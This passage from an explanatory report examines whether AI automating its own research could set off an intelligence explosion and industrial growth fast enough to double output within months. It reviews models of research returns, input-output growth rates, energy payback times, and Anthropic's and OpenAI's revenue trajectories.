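Training time also limits progress, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can become infinite only if this time shrinks towards zero. Suppose a = 1.2, b = 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. After a little over three years, software would be about 8,000 times as efficient, and the next doubling, the fourteenth, would have to take less than one month. Companies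 can avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its main training run, but nobody knows how far this can go. Even with a minimum generation time, progress could be enormous before growth stops accelerating.

### Separating efficiency from capability

In the simple equation, enough copies of a weak AI system are equal to a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore models efficiency (how much work AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can do) separately from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

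For AI research to feed on itself, AI has to both become more efficient and take on new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people hold back research, as in the weak-links argument. If it only takes on new tasks, companies have to spread the same chips over more tasks, so the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. Each kind of improvement has its own returns to research, and progress accelerates without limit only if both returns are above one.

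Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07. He uses METR's time horizons, which doubled about every 131 days after 2023, to infer how fast AI takes over tasks. He attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more computing. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. That gives returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold.

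The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from 96 tasks that METR chose for testing, and a research programme may include far more work that takes months. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work.

To account for such uncertainties, he ran the calculation 200,000 times with different inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs, though he stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. Estimates of how quickly AI becomes more efficient range from about 9% to more than 200% a year. The lowest estimate counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale. If it is right, the returns for efficiency are about 0.1, which is too low for an explosion. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the result,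 more than knowing all the other inputs together.

The model leaves out computing for experiments, so its results probably make an explosion look too likely if experiments are a serious limit. It also leaves out full automation and AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which *AI 2027* relies on heavily.

### Whether the present feedback can sustain itself

The models above describe what would happen if AI did most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the help AI already gives researchers is enough to make acceleration self-sustaining, by which they mean that AI progress keeps speeding up without more people, chips or other outside inputs.

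They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both been tripling each year, so doubling research effort doubles software efficiency (returns to research of one). In Epoch AI's data, doubling the computing used for training goes with a rise of about 4.5 points in the index, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. The feedback is self-sustaining if those 4.5 points in turn double effective research, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

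The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. A doubling of software efficiency would then raise research effort by roughly half, too little to double efficiency again.

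Even this estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would mean about 4% per point. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

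The threshold is at least as uncertain as the measurement. Ho estimated in 2026 that AI software was becoming ten times more efficient each year, counting every stage of development. If that is correct and research effort still triples each year, returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% figure. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster, each unit of it achieves less, which raises the threshold again.

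Weaker feedback still speeds up progress. At 9% a point and with returns of one, doubling outside research inputs would eventually produce about 2.3 doublings of software efficiency, compared with one doubling without the feedback. An AI company could therefore get a large and lasting speed-up from its own systems and still need to keep hiring people and buying chips.

Acceleration may also end soon after it starts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They think spurts are likely because AI is better at improving programs whose speed is easy to measure than at inventing new designs for models.

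Two of the paper's co-authors call its calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026). They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any of the possible limits overwhelming.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies' own figures show that they are quickly automating their research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google also use AI in almost all their technical work, though they don't publish a comparable share.

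These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research becomes. If a programmer spends half her day writing code and half deciding what to write, automating the coding can at most double her output. Code also varies in value, and a company can easily produce more of it without learning more. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet they reported productivity gains about half as large.

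Tadepalli's model gives a rough estimate of how much the 26% could speed up research. If AI can do 26% of research tasks with unlimited computing, and people move to the rest, total research rises at most 2.2-fold at his elasticity of 0.61. That would slightly more than double the pace of progress, or increase it less if researchers duplicate each other's work. The gain could be larger because AI also helps people with tasks it can't do alone, or smaller because experiments are slow. AI could therefore do a quarter of the work without producing a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

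Anthropic bases the 26% on a list of 378 kinds of task, weighted by the staff time each takes. It used its own models for the ratings and publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI has taken over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and build its own successor without people. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing in Anthropic's account along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

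Tests of AI systems' research skill give mixed results. Anthropic compared AI systems with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Claude models from 2025 chose better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), sees no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. Choosing the next step is only part of research, so Anthropic's finding and Naam's reading could both be right.

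### From better AI to higher GDP

Software could improve rapidly without much effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help businesses produce things. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI might become extraordinarily good at programming, mathematics and other work with easily checked answers while improving slowly at nursing, management or construction. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system could discover a learning method that makes AI better at everything.

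The feedback can also run through a company's revenue rather than GDP. When better AI increases that revenue, the company can buy more chips and data, which improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their condition. With the research feedback at 9% a point, the system becomes self-sustaining if each point on the capabilities index also raises the budget for training compute by about 7%. AI companies' revenue has recently tripled each year, so an effect of that size on a company is conceivable, though investors still provide much of the money. It is much harder to imagine each point adding 7% to world GDP. AI progress could therefore accelerate for some time on company revenue and investment before it visibly affected the world economy, but investors would eventually want a return.

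*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how the effect could spread through a network of research sectors. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, so better software might help engineers design better chips, which run more automated researchers. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

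This seems to conflict with Aghion and colleagues' result that automating research alone isn't enough. The main difference is the sector where the research takes place. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as they do across the American economy, machines must also do more than two thirds of goods production. Research returns are much higher in software and chips, so modest automation elsewhere can complete the feedback loop. The simulation's result therefore depends on these returns staying high, and on progress in software and chips making other research much more productive. Davidson and colleagues find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, but they can't show that it will advance that fast.

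Trammell and Korinek conclude more cautiously that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. Fully automating production, however, would raise growth dramatically in almost every model they review. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion very seriously, but accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate other technology. They point to slow experiments and regulation, as Clancy does, and also to the new supply chains that specialised materials need.

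How fast AI can make the economy grow depends heavily on physical work. Jones and Tonetti find that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50%. By a rough calculation, output would reach 2.25 times its original level if the displaced workers moved to other tasks and were equally productive there. Spread over ten years, these gains would add 4% and 8% a year respectively, before counting any new technology AI might invent. For growth to stay above 30% a year, AI would also have to make physical production expand much faster, which means more robots, factories and power stations.

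## How fast factories and energy systems could reproduce

Factories already make almost everything that goes into a new factory, but people have to build and run it. If robots and AI did that work, industry could grow as fast as its equipment could produce more equipment. Researchers can estimate this speed from government data on what each industry buys and how much machinery it uses.

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. At first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, so a beginner could assemble a machine with expert guidance at every step. Robots then take over the physical work, and the factories they run build more robots and factories. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines too small to see build things from tiny components. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that at the robot stage,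 the number of robots could double about once a year. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reached a similar figure from American industrial data in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

### What each industry needs from the others

An input-output table shows what every industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for instance, buy electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.) Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

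To see how these tables lead to a growth rate, suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and labour is free. Each $1 of machines contains 50 cents' worth of steel. It takes $2 of machines to produce $1 of steel a year, and $1 of machines to produce $1 of machines a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If this economy makes $100 billion of machines a year, it needs $50 billion of steel. Making the steel requires $100 billion of machines and making the machines requires another $100 billion, so the economy uses a stock of $200 billion. Of the $100 billion of machines it makes each year, $20 billion replaces worn-out ones. The other $80 billion increases the stock by 40% a year.

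In symbols, if M is the yearly output of machines and g is the growth rate, the stock of machines is 2M, and

M = (g + 0.1) × 2M

M cancels out, which leaves g = 0.4. This is a continuous rate, like all of Binder's growth rates, so the economy doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.7 years. It can't sustain faster growth because it already reinvests everything it makes. Economists call this limit the Von Neumann growth rate.

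The economy can grow at this rate only with the right mix of industries. If $150 billion of the machines were in steelmaking and $50 billion in machine building, the economy would make $50 billion of machines a year. It would need $20 billion of those to replace worn-out machines, and the remaining $30 billion would allow 15% growth. Much of its steelmaking capacity would sit idle. The current US economy also has the wrong mix for rapid growth, and Binder finds that changing it would take several years.

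For many industries, the same balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of every industry's output. A gives the materials that each dollar of output uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital needed to produce that dollar. A computer finds the one mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest rate.

### Doubling in about a year with present methods

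Binder applied this method to 398 American industries, using tables for 2017, and added one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four people because it works almost around the clock. For computing, he uses the same estimate of the brain's speed as Erdil and Besiroglu, which implies that one server can replace more than a hundred workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Replacing one manual worker, which takes both a robot and computing, therefore costs about $11,000.

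The table gives the resulting growth rates per year, with all output reinvested.

| Use of existing plant | Free labour | Central costs | Robots and computing ten times as costly | Doubling time at central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| At full capacity during present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 12 months |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 11 months |
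| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 7 months |

A rate of 0.56 means growth of 75% over a year. Binder's comparison of 18 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), including the United States, gives similar results. The rates with free labour range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable.

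These rates are well above the 28% a year that the previous calculation gave for a fully automated economy that reinvested everything. That calculation assumed capital worth three times annual output, which is reasonable for a country full of houses, shops and hotels. The fastest-growing economy in Binder's model makes almost nothing for consumers. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to 20%, mostly to build more industry. Robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, which is why making both ten times as expensive reduces growth by less than half.

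Binder's rates are much lower than Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give for such cheap workers. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that an AI worker would need very little equipment, while Binder assumes that each job needs the equipment it uses in factories today. The two methods nearly agree when workers are expensive. At about $110,000 a worker, the formula gives 36 cents of output per dollar before wear, and Binder's model gives growth of 0.33 after wear. The assumption about equipment therefore explains most of the gap.

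Binder's figures measure physical output. He doesn't convert them into GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse if machines could make more machines so quickly. In the earlier example of factories and human services, GDP likewise grew much more slowly than physical output.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Fast growth would use up the best deposits first, so miners would have to dig deeper and process poorer ore. Binder models this by raising the amount of equipment that mining needs per dollar of output. Growth falls from 0.79 to 0.70 if mining and drilling need twice as much equipment, and to 0.32 if they need ten times as much.

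Most of that drop comes from oil and gas. Metals have a much smaller effect, because steel is the main metal a fast-growing economy needs and iron ore is plentiful. Copper is scarcer. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it, nearly all of which is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. The next ore to be mined would then contain about 0.37% copper instead of 0.5%, and mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper.

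In a tenfold larger economy, the ore's copper content would fall to about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring. Dysprosium, a rare metal used in the strong magnets of electric motors, is harder to replace because ordinary ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. But miners could get more dysprosium by processing far more rare-earth ore and discarding most of the other metals.

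Oil would run short within a few years. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels, and producers could recover about 1,500 billion more with present methods. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that increasing it fivefold would take more than the recoverable oil that remains. Gas would last longer, and coal longer still. Chemical plants can turn coal into liquid fuel, but burning so much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

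An economy that switched to electricity would grow more slowly, because solar plants, batteries and nuclear reactors need a lot of equipment for the energy they deliver. With the costs expected for 2030 and plants running around the clock, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder accepts that four hours isn't enough to get through a night, so an economy with a reliable solar supply would grow more slowly than that. It could avoid some of the extra batteries by running the factories that use the most power only during the day, but those factories would be idle much of the time.

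### Waiting for buildings, and consuming some of the output

A half-finished factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. At ordinary growth rates this delay matters little, but an economy that doubles every ten months could more than quadruple during a two-year building project.

A simple equation shows the effect. Suppose each dollar of equipment produces 80 cents' worth of new equipment a year. Without delays, growth is 0.8. If new equipment takes half a year to start working, growth has to satisfy

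g = 0.8 × e^(−0.5g)

where e is about 2.718. The solution is 0.59. If the equipment became ten times as productive but the delay stayed the same, growth would rise only to 2.4, about four times as fast. So the faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more it has to gain from shorter delays.

Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because materials arrive throughout construction, a six-month average delay corresponds to a construction time of about a year. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average delay for buildings were two years, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even with no delay for equipment.

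Electricity networks take longer to build. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports lead times of two to four years for large transformers and seven to ten years or more for high-voltage transmission lines. No economy could double every year if it had to wait that long for essential equipment. Binder replies that a transformer takes about three months to make and that customers spend the rest of the time in a queue. Much of the delay for transmission lines comes from permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits. An economy could also put factories next to power stations. Binder's growth rates therefore assume both that robots can build quickly and that governments let them.

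People would also want to consume some of what the robots made. Binder estimates that output would double every 20 months if they reinvested half of it. He also uses a standard model of saving, in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. The table adds each effect in turn, with plants running around the clock except for maintenance.

| Effect added | Growth rate | Doubling time |
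|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

A rate of 0.32 means growth of 38% a year, still above the 30% threshold for explosive growth. But the second row is optimistic about energy. Binder intends it to cover the switch away from fossil fuels, although his own calculation for solar power with batteries gives 0.45 instead of 0.70. If delays and consumption reduced the 0.45 rate in the same proportions, the result would be about 0.21, or growth of 23% a year. By these figures, even a fully automated economy would fall somewhat short of explosive growth if it used present technology, gave up fossil fuels and let people consume a large share of its output.

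### Cheaper factories and older methods

Robots wouldn't need to copy American industry as it was in 2017. Companies designed its factories around low interest rates and expensive workers who need offices, parking spaces and cafeterias. Later in the series, Binder estimates how much faster industry could grow if its methods suited robots.

With delays modelled in more detail and construction as fast as the best present examples, the growth rate starts at 0.68 per year. Removing the buildings and services that exist only for human workers raises it to 0.88. Binder is most confident about this change. He then considers bringing ordinary factories closer to the standard of the best ones, using more robots and less specialised machinery, and building equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so there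 is little point in paying extra for durability. Together, all these changes raise the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 per year, a doubling time of about six months.

Older production methods could also help factories reproduce faster. Binder calculated that, assuming free labour, the Von Neumann rate of the American economy has fallen by more than half since 1947. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machines, which made each worker more productive but increased the equipment needed for each tonne of steel. If robot labour is cheap, a steel mill with many robot workers and simple machinery can be the better choice.

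Binder therefore let a computer choose the best method for each product from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across at least some of those years. Adding the old methods to most of the earlier changes raises the growth rate to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year. Binder's central estimate for existing and past methods is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

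The upper part of this range is much less certain than the lower part. For shorter-lived equipment, Binder used engineering estimates from Anthropic's Claude and didn't test how far each machine could be simplified. Estimates of how readily companies replace machinery with labour come from small changes in wages, but a robot would cost only about 8% as much as the worker it replaced. He also didn't recalculate the effects of running out of oil and good ore, and the switch to electricity could cancel much of the gain.

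### How soon a power system repays its energy

Every new power station, mine and factory takes energy to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days, which is how long it takes to produce enough energy to make another panel. A power system with a payback time of T years therefore can't grow faster than 1 ÷ T a year, even if nothing else limits its growth.

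Binder calculated payback times for the main American industries, again removing everything that exists only for human workers. In an all-electric economy powered by present solar plants, electricity has a payback time of about 1.6 years, far longer than any other industry he lists. Machine tools take about a month to produce the equivalent of the machine tools used to make them. Energy alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy grows at 0.48 a year. With today's mix of fuels, the economy grows at 1.15 a year. The first part of the series gave 0.61 for solar power without batteries at 2023 costs, so the result depends a good deal on how the model represents a solar plant.

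Better technology could greatly shorten the time a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. Most of the material in solar panels today is there to protect them from the weather for 25 years. Binder describes a panel that would last only one year, made of plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. Making a square metre would take about 4 megajoules. In a sunny place, it would generate an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would produce that much energy in a little over a day.

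The rest of the system needs more energy than the panels. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt delivered. One watt is one joule a second, so the payback time is 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. The factories that make all this equipment also take energy to build. The faster the economy grows, the younger its factories are, and the less each has produced to make up for the energy spent on it. Binder's estimate for the whole system, with g now measured per day, is

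g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. Delays in production and construction raise the doubling time to 16 days. The four designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, have minimum doubling times between 9 and 23 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the design with batteries and a long power line would take about a month to double, even without delays.

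No one has built such a system. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale in the form Binder proposes. One of the battery's catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Binder also considers only energy and the equipment that supplies it. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains, and any of them could limit the economy to much slower growth. His result removes one reason to think that a whole economy could never double in weeks, but it doesn't show that this is possible.

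### What living things show

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the energy payback time of solar panels limits how fast an industrial economy can grow. Another replied that no law of physics requires the payback time to be a year rather than a day or two, because duckweed, a small floating plant, can double that quickly. Some microscopic algae and bacteria that live on sunlight double every couple of hours in good conditions.

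These organisms show that sunlight and common materials can support very fast reproduction. Their small size helps, because a leaf a few cells thick has a large surface area for its weight, and materials don't have to travel far through it. This is one reason to expect nanotechnology, if anyone develops it, to reproduce faster than ordinary factories.

But duckweed only copies itself. It doesn't smelt metal, send electricity to a city or produce machines that can do other jobs. It gets its nutrients from the water around it and stops spreading when it has covered the pond. Binder points out that small machines would still need wires and batteries to supply power at night or over long distances, which would keep their doubling time in weeks. If the machines did all their work where they were, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. Biology doesn't show how long people would take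 to invent such machines, or whether they could.

### Chips, land and heat

Advanced computer chips may be the hardest part of an automated economy to expand. Chip production probably has the longest delay of the steps by which AI could speed up its own progress, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. A leading-edge chip spends about 90 days in the factory, and the factory needs highly specialised machines from very few suppliers. An input-output table averages these machines with simpler equipment, so it might not show a shortage of one essential tool.

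Binder answers that chips would make up only a small part of a fast-growing economy, so the economy could compensate for long delays by building more chip factories early. Older types of chip would also be easier to make in large numbers. This answer is reasonable for an economy that doubles once a year, because the 90 days a chip spends in production is only a quarter of the doubling time. It doesn't work for an economy that doubles every 13 days, which would grow more than a hundredfold in those 90 days. Chips would also make up a larger part of the economy if AI systems needed far more computing than the brain.

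Land limits how long fast growth could last. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts) of energy. At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's panels could supply that from about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden. Covering all the land on Earth with them would supply about 6,000 terawatts, 333 times present use. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over eight years.

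Nuclear power would need less land but would release extra heat. Using a hundred times as much energy as today would add about 3.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. These limits don't rule out several very fast doublings, but a growth rate of 0.79 could last only for years on Earth, not generations.

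### Who would buy the output

Demand for goods isn't much of a limit on growth in the short run. Some readers of Binder's series doubted that people would want so many goods, since few people could keep doubling the number of cars they use every year. But Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double more than three times before the present population had that much.

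After that, most output would have to go to something other than ordinary consumption. The owners of factories could keep building more factories, but the Foundation for American Innovation's objection applies, since investors expect someone to buy the final product. Governments might not need a profit, and an arms race could absorb almost any amount of production. If two countries start with equal output and can each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have more than twice the output of the second after two years. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview about the series, Binder argues that such competition makes it hard for any country to choose slow growth. But countries have agreed to limit weapons before, and a government that feared uncontrolled robots might accept slower growth in return for safety.

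Binder's reply about tasks that machines can't do resembles the weak-links calculation with workers free to move. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. But the workers would need the right skills in the right places, which would be hard to arrange in four years if the last task were, say, maintaining chip-making machines.

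In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post that shares the interview, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks his analyses give very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder claims in his article's title that AGI "will" cause one. He derives his growth rates by assuming that robots can do all the work and that their owners reinvest most of the output, but he doesn't estimate the probability of either. In the series, he treats full automation as an open technical question and argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. But someone could expect full automation and slower growth if they thought that governments would restrict construction, that people would consume most of the output, or that the switch from fossil fuels would take a large share of investment.

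## How fast firms and technologies have expanded

A fully automated economy that doubles every year exists only in calculations, but single companies and products have often grown faster than that, partly because they can take workers, materials and customers from the rest of the economy. Their histories give some idea of how long such growth lasts and what ends it.

### How growth changes with size and age

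In 1931, the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that large and small companies have the same expected growth rate. Economists still use his rule as a first approximation. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (1996), by Michael Stanley and colleagues, examined listed American manufacturers from 1975 to 1991 and found that growth rates vary less among large companies. The spread of growth rates (their standard deviation) falls by about 30% with each tenfold increase in sales. It is about a quarter as large at $10 billion in sales as at $1 million, so very large companies rarely double or halve in a year.

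Stanley and colleagues found that company growth rates follow a tent-shaped distribution with longer tails than a bell curve, which makes extreme growth much more common. Under this distribution, a company would beat the average by five standard deviations about once in 2,400 years, compared with about once in 3.5 million years under a bell curve.

A company's age also affects how fast it grows. In *Who Creates Jobs?* (2013), John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda used American census records to show that small companies add jobs faster mainly because many of them are new. Among companies of the same age, size makes little systematic difference. New companies also fail more often, so the histories of famous survivors are a poor guide to what a typical start-up can expect.

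Software companies usually grow more slowly as their revenue rises. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing companies with revenue above $50 million suggest that the growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. At that pace, a company growing 200% a year at $50 million would be growing 13% to 40% a year at $800 million.

The table lists some of the fastest expansions at large scale, using figures from the companies' annual reports.

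| Company | Period | Revenue | Increase | Growth in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1997–1999 | $148 million to $1.6 billion | 11-fold in two years | 68% |
| Google | 2001–2003 | $86 million to $1.5 billion | 17-fold in two years | 118% |
| Zoom | Year to January 2021 | $623 million to $2.7 billion | 4.3-fold in one year | 55% |
| Moderna | 2020–2021 | $803 million to $18.5 billion | 23-fold in one year | 4% |
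| Nvidia | Two years to January 2025 | $27 billion to $131 billion | 4.8-fold in two years | 65% |

Moderna grew fastest because governments had ordered its Covid-19 vaccine in advance. Its revenue fell by almost two thirds in 2023, after most people who wanted the vaccine had received it. Nvidia started from a much larger base, and its customers kept buying more of its AI chips.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

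Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in late 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports $4.59 billion for 2025, about twelve times the 2024 figure, and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The table combines these totals with quarterly results from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Quarters missing from the articles were calculated by subtraction.

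| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Yearly increase at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | 4.8-fold |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 131% | 29-fold |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36-fold |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold |

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but that growth would have been only 52% without them. But the new rate is almost the same as in late 2025, when revenue was about one-eighth as large. The first half of 2026 may have been an exceptional spurt during a longer period of very fast growth.

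Companies often quote a run rate, which is their latest monthly or quarterly revenue scaled up to a year. It is more current than annual revenue, but it assumes that customers will keep spending at the same rate. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $30 billion in April 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives the company's figures as $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. The company has warned that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

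OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, so its figures are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for the third-quarter figure, which was almost three times that of a year earlier. OpenAI told investors in September that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports the same level two months later, with quarterly results nearly 20% below the company's projections. These reports don't support the earlier figure of nearly $70 billion in annual recurring revenue, which Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, attributed to unnamed sources in late September.

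The two companies' revenue totals aren't directly comparable. When a cloud provider sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some cloud providers' sales of its models. This difference can exaggerate Anthropic's lead, but it doesn't explain a twelvefold rise in Anthropic's revenue within a year.

### What an extrapolation can show

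A company with a revenue run rate of $65 billion, a little below Anthropic's in September 2026, would pass American GDP, now about $31 trillion, in two years and eight months if it grew tenfold every year. Its run rate would be $650 billion after one year, $6.5 trillion after two and $65 trillion after three. A company starting from $81 billion and growing 4.6-fold a year, as in Anthropic's latest quarter, would take just under four years to pass American GDP.

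The calculation proves that either the company's growth will slow or the economy will change enormously, but it doesn't show which is more likely. The same is true of any company that outgrows the economy for long enough. If a restaurant chain with $4 billion in revenue kept growing 15% a year, its revenue would pass today's American GDP in about 64 years, but nobody concludes from this that restaurants will transform the economy.

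Revenue also isn't the same as GDP. If a law firm pays for Claude and bills its clients for the work, GDP counts only the final legal service, and the payment to Anthropic is part of the cost of providing it. Anthropic in turn pays other companies for computing. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue. Some of that revenue would have gone to other software companies anyway. But customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, and revenue doesn't include that extra benefit.

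A more useful projection assumes that growth slows, as it ordinarily does. If Anthropic's revenue started at $81 billion, growing 4.6-fold a year, and the growth rate fell by a third each time revenue doubled, revenue would reach about $2.6 trillion after four years, or about $1.3 trillion if the rate fell by half each time. Even these figures are far above what professional forecasters expected in the spring of 2026, when an HSBC analyst projected $241 billion for Anthropic in 2030. Investors don't seem to expect trillions soon either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some doubt whether the company can keep growing so fast while rivals offer cheaper open-source models.

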